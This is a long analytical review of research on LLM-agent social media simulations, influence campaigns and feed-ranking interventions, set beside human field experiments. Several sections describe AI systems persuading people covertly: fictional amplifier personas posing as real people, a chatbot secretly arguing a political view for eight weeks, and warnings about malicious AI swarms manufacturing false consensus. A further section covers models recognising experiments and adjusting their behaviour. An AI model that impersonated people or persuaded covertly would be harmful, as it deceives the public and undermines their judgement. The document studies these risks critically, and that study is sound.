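No schedule was best against every opponent. On the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, the supporting campaign gained 0.15 points on a scale from −1 to 1 when it sent its messages early and its opponent sent them late. It gained 0.06 when both sent them early and 0.03 when both sent them late. The opposing campaign therefore did better when it sent its messages at the same time as the other side, which favours a prompt defence over a late one. The evidence is fairly thin, because the average advantage of avoiding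 the opponent's schedule was 0.042, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.072.

The agent assigned to argue that a childhood vaccine causes autism debunked the claim in 97% of its messages. Going by the assigned roles alone, a researcher would have credited the official debunker with defeating an opponent that was on the same side. Even without any campaign, the users drifted towards rejecting the claim, which accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent effect. A simulated defence can look effective because the attacker argues against its assigned position, and researchers need to read the attacker's messages to rule this out.

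### Six changes to the platform

Larooij and Törnberg used their network of 500 partisan agents to test changes that a platform could make before any attack. The first four changes in the table affect only posts by strangers, which make up half of each feed.

| Change | Followers of the most popular agent | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 8% of links cross party lines |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Extremity more closely linked to influence |
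| Fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | No measurable effect on partisan sorting |
| More posts from the opposing party | 188 | Little effect |
| More posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 13% of links cross party lines |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost slightly more |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little effect |

Promoting empathetic and reasoned posts, an approach known as bridging, was the only change that made the network noticeably less segregated. It moved the average E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, a modest improvement given that one of the five runs without changes also reached −0.74. Bridging also weakened the link between partisanship and influence, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

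Larooij and Törnberg describe the effects as upper bounds, because they applied each change more strongly than a commercial platform would. This description is doubtful for the feed changes, which applied to only half of the posts. Agents with less partisan personas might also respond more to the changes.

None of the six changes was tested against an attacker, and some could matter more under attack. Showing the newest posts first would stop fake likes and reposts from moving a post up the feed, and hiding the counts would stop them from making a post look popular to readers.

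Position in the feed seems to have a strong effect on simulated users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, adding two news posts at random positions led to 0.23 engagements with news per step, and adding four led to 0.36. Moving two to the top of the feed led to 1.62. Placing a correction at the top might therefore achieve more than posting it twice.

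However, the model receives the feed as one long text, and without any intervention 70% of engagement went to the first three posts. The researchers warn that the order of posts in the prompt may have inflated the effect. The only effect they checked against human behaviour was that of adding posts. In the simulation, each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news's share of engagement by 1.1 to 1.3 points. A field experiment on YouTube found a similar rise of 1.4 points for viewing.

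### Is counter-amplification covert influence?

The amplifiers in Lin and colleagues' simulation are fictional people. One is Quintin, a friendly 40-year-old fitness trainer from Texas who promotes rational dialogue. The prompt tells the amplifiers to "speak as a real person" and to chat as they would with a friend. A reader who sees Quintin and a dozen others agree cannot know that a single strategist chose their argument, number and timing. The attackers use the same deception with different content, and it prevents readers from judging who is speaking and why.

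Lin and colleagues reply that they studied these personas only in simulation and oppose deception in any real deployment. They say automated accounts should identify themselves, for instance as certified fact-checking bots, and never impersonate people. They also call for platform oversight and continuous auditing, and describe coordination as a tool of governance, not of "artificial consensus formation".

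The researchers tested deceptive amplifiers but recommend transparent ones. This answers the charge that they are recommending sock puppets, but it leaves their results without a clear application. They write that the amplifiers work by "signaling broader, evidence-based alignment in the discussion", and they achieved little without them. A label would tell readers that the apparent agreement comes from one operator. The researchers also acknowledge that people may resist a message because it comes from a machine, which their simulation does not model.

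How much labelling the amplifiers as bots would weaken their effect depends on why they work. Labelled bots might do nearly as well as unlabelled ones if ordinary users respond to the number of moderate comments they read, but labelling would remove most of the effect if users respond to the belief that many independent people agree. Lin and colleagues could test this in their simulation by marking every amplifier's comments as automated.

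Disclosure would also not settle who decides which views need moderating. The analyst flags strong criticism as grounds for intervention, and the reward does not distinguish a conspiracy theory from a justified complaint. A government or company could use such a system, even a fully labelled one, to calm criticism of itself.

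## What happens to real people on real platforms

Researchers have measured most of the same outcomes in real social media users as in simulations, though usually one at a time. Some track how far posts spread, some ask people how angry they feel, and others record political views before and after weeks of use. Hostile posts make people angrier while they are reading, and a week of seeing more of them lowers warmth towards the opposing party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. But political opinions usually change very little, except straight after a conversation designed to change them.

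### What people share

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checking organisations had investigated. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to human users. Simulated users on MOSAIC, by contrast, engaged more with true news.

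A year earlier, Brady and colleagues found in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017) that each extra moral-emotional word, such as "hate", in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. Neither study was an experiment, so false or moralising posts may have spread for other reasons, such as novelty or the fame of the people who posted them.

Later work supports the link between heated language and engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 replication and meta-analysis by Brady and others as evidence that moralising posts get more engagement, and a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues that found toxic posts have a causal effect on engagement. But it also cites growing evidence that most people rarely see misleading content, so a false story can spread faster than a true one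 and still not reach the typical user.

Hostile posts may attract engagement partly because they are political. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that X users engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones.

People's beliefs can change separately from what they share. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it. When participants then wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while arguments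 for it had little effect. A campaign could therefore mislead people without getting them to spread its claims, although the study tested this only with mock posts.

### Anger in the feed

Piccardi and colleagues also tested how hostile posts affect the people who read them. In the summer of 2024, X users installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and then reordered them for seven. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and counted the post as hostile if it had at least four. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and another inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Each had a separate control group with unaltered feeds, and 1,256 people completed the study.

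The table shows the differences from the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

*Science* published the experiment in 2025. A Northeastern University summary reports the same result for warmth, a change of about two degrees in either direction. The confidence intervals are wide. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the interval for the later change in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

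One experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet warmth changed by about the same amount in both. A few extra hostile posts may matter as much as removing nearly all of them, or the estimates may be too rough to tell.

After the experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. In the feed, people had rated how they felt at the time from 0 to 100, but afterwards they recalled how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the previous week, on a five-point scale. If hostile posts had repeatedly made them angry that week, an accurate answer should have reflected it. The null result may therefore reflect poor recall or a coarse scale as well as fading anger.

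In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) also measured reactions straight after reading, asking Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own political group and the other one. Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm left people with a better view of their own side and a worse view of the other. The researchers point out that such immediate reactions do not establish that an algorithm has a lasting effect.

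### Feelings about parties and views on policy

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users in several large experiments. They restored chronological order, limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. Stray and colleagues describe the outcome as "robust null effects" on polarisation and other political attitudes. Chronological order substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, so a weak intervention cannot explain its null result.

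Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, argue that switching an algorithm off is the wrong way to measure its effect on people who have already used it for years. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 41% had an unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

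Switching off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on people who had started on it. The researchers attribute the difference to whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, users began to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after switching to a chronological feed.

This is a plausible explanation for Meta's null results, but the two comparisons involve different people. Only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who chose it may respond differently to a change. Switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same users would be a better test.

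Neither switch changed affective polarisation. Participants shifted their policy views towards one side without becoming more hostile to the other party, so a study that measured only feelings about the parties would have missed the shift.

Stray and colleagues did find a change in party feelings in an experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 election. They reordered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 desktop users with one of five algorithms or left them unchanged. The algorithms promoted content such as reasoned and compassionate posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible outlets. Taken together, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between users' ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, because users felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

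Promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic and outraged posts significantly reduced polarisation, by 0.04 standard deviations. Promoting bridging posts alone did not significantly reduce it. The two versions did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that removing hostility matters more than adding civility. The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

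All these experiments changed what individual participants saw, while nearly everyone else used the platform as before. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because users would influence each other and politicians and journalists would adjust what they post. This prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

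The best-studied real attack is the campaign by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans before the 2016 election. US government reports concluded that the campaign aimed to deepen polarisation, and investigators and researchers generally agree that it also tried to help Donald Trump. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views of the campaign's posts in two and a half months.

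View counts are a poor guide to influence because they don't show who saw the posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. 1% of these users accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their timelines, with a median of zero, compared with averages of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

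Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Trump. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, rather than from following the Russian accounts. Other users therefore amplified the campaign's messages, though few people received them regularly.

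Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before the campaign with their views just before the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in positions on eight issues, in ideology or in vote choice. They also found none with changes in perceived polarisation, meaning how far apart respondents placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the issues. This measure is different from the spread of users' own opinions and from their dislike of the other party. The model's central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point drop to a 0.78-point rise.

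These results make a large effect on the typical user unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The researchers could exclude relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 attitude measures, so they could have missed an effect of 0.12, the size that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithm. The study also had no randomly assigned control group. Since 1% of the sample is about 15 people, it offers little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure.

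### A chatbot that argues covertly

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company that wanted to influence people would presumably be less obvious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether subtler persuasion works.

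Researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters, who had already spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

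| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words on basic income per relevant conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

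The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both changes are in the direction the chatbot argued and are measured against people who had received no persuasion.

In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure explains only part of the result. The estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment.

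Some of the remaining difference comes from timing, because the effect of the open conversation had no time to wear off. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, assignment to the covert version had an effect of 0.099. The researchers chose this group afterwards, so the figure is only suggestive.

Attention probably matters too. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work reasonably well if people spend time on the subject. In the main experiment, though, participants noticed some bias despite its subtlety and became slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot.

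The open conversation fits other evidence that AI is very persuasive when someone agrees to listen. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the humans chose their issues and researched them in advance. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

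The attackers that Lin and colleagues simulated mostly vented instead of arguing, so they gave up most of this advantage. But accounts on a social network can put a message in front of people who never asked about the subject, although those people can scroll past it.

### People in a network of simulated users

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, recruited 122 people to use a simulated platform resembling X for ten minutes. Each participant was the only human among 30 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, which had already filled the site with posts and comments about universal basic income.

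In the polarised version, agents with extreme opinions on both sides wrote emotional, confident posts. In the moderate version, agents expressed doubt and took opposing views seriously. The researchers also varied whether the feed favoured one side. Participants then rated the discussion on scales from 1 to 5.

| Participants' rating | Moderate discussion | Polarised discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion was emotional | 2.44 | 3.58 |
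| Group identities drove the discussion | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Users expressed uncertainty | 2.90 | 2.07 |

The difference in perceived emotion is very large, at 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference for group identity is 0.73. Participants were rating the discussion, not their own state, and someone can see that people in a thread are furious while feeling calm or bored. The paper's claim that polarised exchanges amplified participants' emotional responses therefore goes beyond what the questionnaire measured.

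Agents with stronger opinions were also prompted to write with more certainty and emotion, so the ratings mainly confirm that human readers noticed the difference. That is still useful, because simulations of hostile threads would have little to do with human experience if people could not tell a heated discussion among agents from a calm one.

Participants' opinions on basic income did not change significantly. They moved about 0.14 points further against it on a five-point scale after polarised discussions than after moderate ones, and the published test implies a 95% interval from almost no difference to about 0.3 points. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved opinion on the same subject by 0.05 points in eight weeks. The experiment comparing polarised and moderate discussions was so small that it could easily miss an effect of that size, or one several times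 larger.

The study also could not show a lasting effect, because the researchers questioned participants as soon as the ten minutes were over. They could question the same people again weeks later to see whether any effect lasts. To measure how much either discussion changed people's minds, they would also need a group that read nothing.

People also wrote fewer comments in the polarised version, an average of 0.28 each compared with 0.77. (The paper gives 122 participants, but its totals for likes, comments and other actions imply 137.) If hostility makes some people stop commenting, the average tone reflects only those who continue, so a platform's comments could become angrier even if no individual did.

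### Warnings about coordinated AI accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could remove the limits on campaigns like the Russian one. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm could work across several platforms with very little human supervision.

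The researchers' main concern is that thousands of apparently independent accounts could create a false consensus in many communities at once. They also worry about coordinated harassment that drives critics out of public life, and about propaganda that ends up in the training data of future models. They say these harms depend largely on how platforms rank posts and whether they tolerate fake accounts.

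Some of this activity is already happening. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin operation called the Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs collecting training data will find them. Neither example shows a change in anyone's opinion. For the Pravda network to influence the public, a model would have to learn and repeat its claims, and users would have to believe them.

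*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although the technology they would need is advancing quickly. It distinguishes swarms from people who use AI to write propaganda and from centrally managed networks of fake personas, so a deepfake or an AI-written article is not evidence of a swarm. The coordination that Orlando and colleagues observed was simulated, so it shows what agents can do in a test but is not evidence that anyone has deployed them.

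Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 campaign as an example of how expensive and slow human-run operations are. AI would make posts cheaper, but the campaign's posts went mostly to a few people who already agreed with them, and more posts might just reach the same people more often. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do better by mapping communities and tailoring messages to each one. No field study has yet tested whether this would reach people who disagree or have no opinion.

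In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers real influence from laboratory results, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see from outside. To detect one, researchers would need a list of the accounts involved, a record of who received their posts, and measurements of those people's opinions from before the campaign began, all of which Eady and colleagues had for 2016.

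## Can a simulated result be carried over to a real platform?

In the simulation by Lin and colleagues, malicious agents made other users' comments gloomier or angrier but left the extremity of their views almost unchanged. Someone might infer that a similar group of accounts on X or Reddit would do the same to people. That inference needs five premises:

1. The comparison isolates the adversary, so nothing else explains the difference between the two networks.
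2. The result survives changes to the prompt, the format of the personas, the backbone model and the feed.
3. Agents respond to hostile content and social pressure as people do.
4. The simulated network, its feed and its share of malicious accounts resemble those of a real platform.
5. The scores mean the same for agents as for people.

If the adversary caused the difference and the result holds under such changes, it is a sound finding about language models. The other three premises connect that finding to people, and researchers need human data, rather than more simulations, to establish them.

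### How many published simulations meet basic standards

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to represent people. They asked whether each simulation had operational validity, meaning that its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Their minimum standard is that researchers check the outcome or mechanism they want to explain, compare it with human data or a preregistered experiment, and report several runs with some variation in the settings.

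Many papers relied on whether the agents' behaviour looked believable, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism being studied. An attack experiment could pass a believability check because its simulated users write plausible posts, even if they react to abuse very differently from people. One person classified all 35 papers, and the search dates from March 2025, before most of the attack experiments with language-model users.

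A larger audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), covers 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six principles. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each one, excluding studies that reported too little to tell.

| Principle | What it requires | All 576 studies | 35 on polarisation | 31 on misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have diverse backgrounds | 85.4 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
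| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to statistics supplied by the researchers | 92.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state over time | 83.5 | 95.2 | 57.1 |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7 | 46.4 | 30.8 |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on a comparison with human data | 36.1 | 58.1 | 69.0 |

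Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six principles, while 91.1% clearly broke at least one.

The figure of 14 depends a good deal on which judge is used. Six language models judged whether each study's prompts steered the agents, and a study failed if at least three decided that they did. GPT-5.6-Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini-3.7-Flash 73%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The models also tended to count ordinary personality traits as steering, while the human judges considered them necessary, so some of the failed studies probably should have passed.

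Other tests were lenient. A study met the Profile principle if its agents had just a job title, and it met the Realism principle if it made a comparison with human data, even if the match was poor. So a study that meets all six principles has avoided some common mistakes, but its conclusions may still be wrong.

### Did the attackers cause the difference?

Lin and colleagues accounted for baseline drift by including a network without attackers. It is harder to account for an effect that attackers and prompts produce together, which is possible here because the ordinary users' prompts told them to mirror others.

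*The PIMMUR Principles* gives an idea of how much a line like that can matter. It reran an earlier simulation in which two agents start with a piece of fake news and then talk to others at random. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, because humans often do. With that sentence, 56.1% of agents believed the story, and without it 32.8% did, a difference of 23.3 points (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). The sentence therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the belief. The paper describes the original result as having "largely collapsed", which is too strong when a third of the agents still believed the story.

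Lin and colleagues told the simulated users in both networks to mirror others, so that instruction alone, without the attackers, cannot explain the gap between the networks. But the size of the gap applies only to users given that instruction, and no real platform gives it.

This premise is the easiest to repair. It only requires further runs with a plainer prompt and a fixed list of threads, in case the two networks differed in which threads were scored.

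### Changing the prompt, the model and the feed

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when it received this persona as a plain paragraph, compared with 23.0% when it received the same persona as a descriptive bullet list.

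The gap of 75.2 percentage points comes from the October 2026 version of the research. A version from May, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports shifts of up to 76 points in one model, where the same change moved another model by only 1. In the October version, the largest effect of persona format was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who had tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that format hardly matters.

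Switching from a paragraph to a bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, far less than when two copies of the model played each other. Interaction seemed to magnify the effect of format, possibly because the two copies retaliated against each other, but the comparison is uneven. Both players received the new format when GPT-5.2 played itself, while only one did when it faced a fixed strategy. One of the fixed opponents also always defects, which gives a payoff-maximising player little reason to cooperate in any format.

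Ye and colleagues ran a second test that is closer to social media, with 100 agents whose opinions stayed fixed for 15 rounds. When they rewrote GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points into prose, the agents in matched runs chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose personas, the share of replies and reposts directed at users from other opinion groups was 5.2 percentage points higher.

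The network therefore became less sorted by opinion. Its stance assortativity, which measures how much users interact with others who share their views, was 0.194 lower. Changing how often agents were active shifted this measure by 0.068, and changing the number of recommended posts shifted it by 0.001. For GPT-5.2, the layout of the persona mattered far more than the number of recommended posts. Ye and colleagues did not vary how the feed ranked posts, which could matter more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the layout had no significant effect on assortativity.

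These results should worry anyone who reports a single level of cooperation or segregation, but an attack experiment reports the difference between two networks. If prose personas made everyone's comments 10 points more positive, with or without attackers, the effect of the attack would stay the same. So the sensitivity that Ye and colleagues found does not overturn the results of Lin and colleagues, but researchers need to run both the attacked and unattacked networks under each persona format before they can call the effect stable.

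When the researchers reran the fake-news simulation with prompts that were worded differently but meant the same thing, the instruction to show confirmation bias still increased belief, but by 16.1 points instead of 23.3.

Ye and colleagues propose a robustness audit for such cases, using a list of 13 kinds of choice that researchers make. Five concern the wording and format of the set-up, and eight concern the set-up itself. Researchers first state their claim and decide which choices are part of the phenomenon and which are incidental. They then register the changes they will make, report how much each one alters the result, and narrow the claim to fit the results.

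Suppose the claim is that malicious amplification lowers sentiment. Whether personas are written in prose or bullet points is incidental, so if the effect were 8 points with one format and 1 point with the other, the audit would label the claim "implementation-sensitive". The number of attackers is part of the phenomenon, so if the effect appeared only when attackers wrote a third of the comments, the label would be "scope-limited", meaning the claim could still stand for very heavy attacks. The other two labels are "robust" and "inconclusive".

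### Do agents give in more easily than people?

Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest compared people and language models directly in a study that *npj Complexity* published on 6 November 2026. A report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), describes the method. The researchers used two existing experiments, in which 277 people had assessed energy policies and 284 had decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. Participants knew about other people's choices, such as the share who supported a policy or the number of acquaintances already using the app. The researchers then gave similar tasks to five language models.

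The models generally had lower adoption thresholds, meaning that they adopted a choice after seeing fewer others make it. The researchers put these thresholds into a mathematical model of 18 real friendship networks among American teenagers and replaced a growing share of the teenagers with AI agents. Across 155,520 variants, a choice spread more widely as the share of AI agents rose.

A small difference in thresholds can have a very large effect. Suppose each user hears from ten accounts, two of which are malicious. Agents that join in once two of the ten have done so will all join, while people who wait for a third will all stay out. The attack would spread through the whole simulated network but recruit no one on the real platform, so researchers cannot correct for agents' conformity by, say, halving every result.

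Other evidence suggests that agents follow the crowd too readily. Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the critical review, discusses a test on the OASIS simulator in which a first like or dislike led others to follow. The effect was stronger among agents than among people. Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) reports on a study in *Science Advances* in which agents formed a consensus by adopting the popular view. It also reports on two preprints which suggest that the same mechanism can lead models to accept wrong answers.

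However, none of this research involved angry abuse. People have good reason to choose the messaging app their friends use, because it is useless without them, but nobody gains in the same way from copying a stranger's insults. The models may also be less responsive than people to some kinds of attack. For example, MOSAIC's agents preferred to engage with true news, while false stories on Twitter spread further than true ones. At most, these comparisons suggest that simulations probably exaggerate the effect of apparent agreement, and they provide little evidence about the effect of hostility.

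Agents also seem to link beliefs and behaviour too closely. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys, with 1,571 respondents in total, that asked people whether they believed false claims about health, climate change or pandemic politics and whether they would share them. The researchers then gave language models each respondent's profile and asked them to answer as that person. The rank correlation between believing and sharing was between 0.34 and 0.61 among people, and the models systematically overstated it. The models also relied too heavily on attitudes and habits, and made little use of information about the people respondents discussed things with.

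If simulated agents share only what they believe, a defence could look better than it is, because a correction that reduces belief will also stop the sharing. People sometimes share stories they consider inaccurate, for amusement or to show which side they are on, and a correction may not stop them. However, models that ignore a written description of someone's friends might still respond to those friends' posts in a simulation, since the description is a poor substitute for reading the posts every day.

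### When the model recognises the experiment

A person who guesses the purpose of an experiment may start behaving as they think they should. A language model may do the same, because its training data probably includes descriptions of many classic experiments. When *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from published simulations, the models identified what the study was testing in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for slightly older models in a pilot. The paper concludes that more capable models are less suitable as stand-ins for people, but the pilot used a different and much smaller set of studies, which may explain part of the increase.

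A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge. The best evidence that models do act on it comes from a simulation of friendship and enmity among three agents. Social balance theory predicts, for instance, that people befriend the enemies of their enemies. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. The figure fell to 34.4% when agents had to infer these relationships from conversation.

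Some of that fall may occur because agents find it harder to take sides when they have to guess who their friends' enemies are. The same would be true of people, and of agents whose models had not been trained on texts about the theory. The researchers suggest using models trained only on old texts, which would not describe later experiments. Such models would be interesting to use in a study of social norms, but their training data would contain nothing about social media.

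In an attack simulation, a model that recognises a misinformation study might produce the cautious replies it associates with a good answer, which would make the attack look weaker than it is. Researchers could easily check for this by showing the backbone model the prompts used for the ordinary users and asking what the study is about.

### Fifty users and a very heavy attack

In the propaganda simulation that Ballon reported on, 10 of the 50 agents worked for the campaign. On a platform with 100 million users, the same proportion would be 20 million accounts. The attackers in Lin and colleagues' simulation wrote almost one comment for every two by ordinary users. In the last month of the 2016 Russian campaign, by contrast, US Twitter users received, on average, about one Russian post for every 35 from national news media and politicians. By these comparisons, the simulated attacks are far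 heavier than what most users are likely to experience.

People use only a small part of a platform at a time, though. A local hospital's page might have 50 regular commenters, and a dozen hostile accounts could easily swamp it. A simulation with 50 users may therefore be a reasonable model of a small forum or a single thread under attack, even if it is a bad model of X. But a simulation defended on these grounds can't support claims about public opinion in general.

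A simulated result also can't be scaled up just by keeping the same proportion of attackers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that the effects of interaction change nonlinearly with the number of agents. Fifteen attackers among 50 users might shift the mood while 1,500 among 5,000 did not, or the reverse.

The simulated feed also differs from a real one. A simulated user receives the whole feed in its prompt at every step and never leaves, whereas people scroll past most posts, mute accounts that annoy them, and comment less when a discussion turns hostile. The simulation will therefore miss any change in tone that comes from people leaving. Because a time step does not correspond to an hour or a day, a platform couldn't use an effect's length of 30 steps to estimate how long it would have to respond.

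Some of these gaps are fairly easy to close. Researchers could use a real follower network (as several have done), lower the share of malicious comments in stages, and let users leave. The ranking algorithm is a greater obstacle, because companies keep the details secret and change them often.

### What a sentiment score measures in an agent

When hostile posts filled the feeds of real X users, their self-reported anger rose by 5.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Lin and colleagues' attacked network, sentiment was 8.3 points lower, also on a scale from 0 to 100. The first number comes from asking people how they feel and the second from a language model's labels for comments, so the two aren't directly comparable. A person can be furious and write nothing, or write something rude because it gets likes, but researchers can ask that person about the feeling separately. Asking an agent only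 produces more text from the same model and much the same prompt.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that an attack makes users' comments angrier, not that it makes the users angrier. This would still matter, because other people read the comments. The scores would then only need to be comparable between human and simulated comments.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that discussions written by language models resemble real ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people read Reddit posts, each followed by a real discussion and one written by a language model, and had to pick out the real one. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B (56%). The models were given a very simple prompt and no personas, so a more careful set-up might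 produce more convincing discussions.

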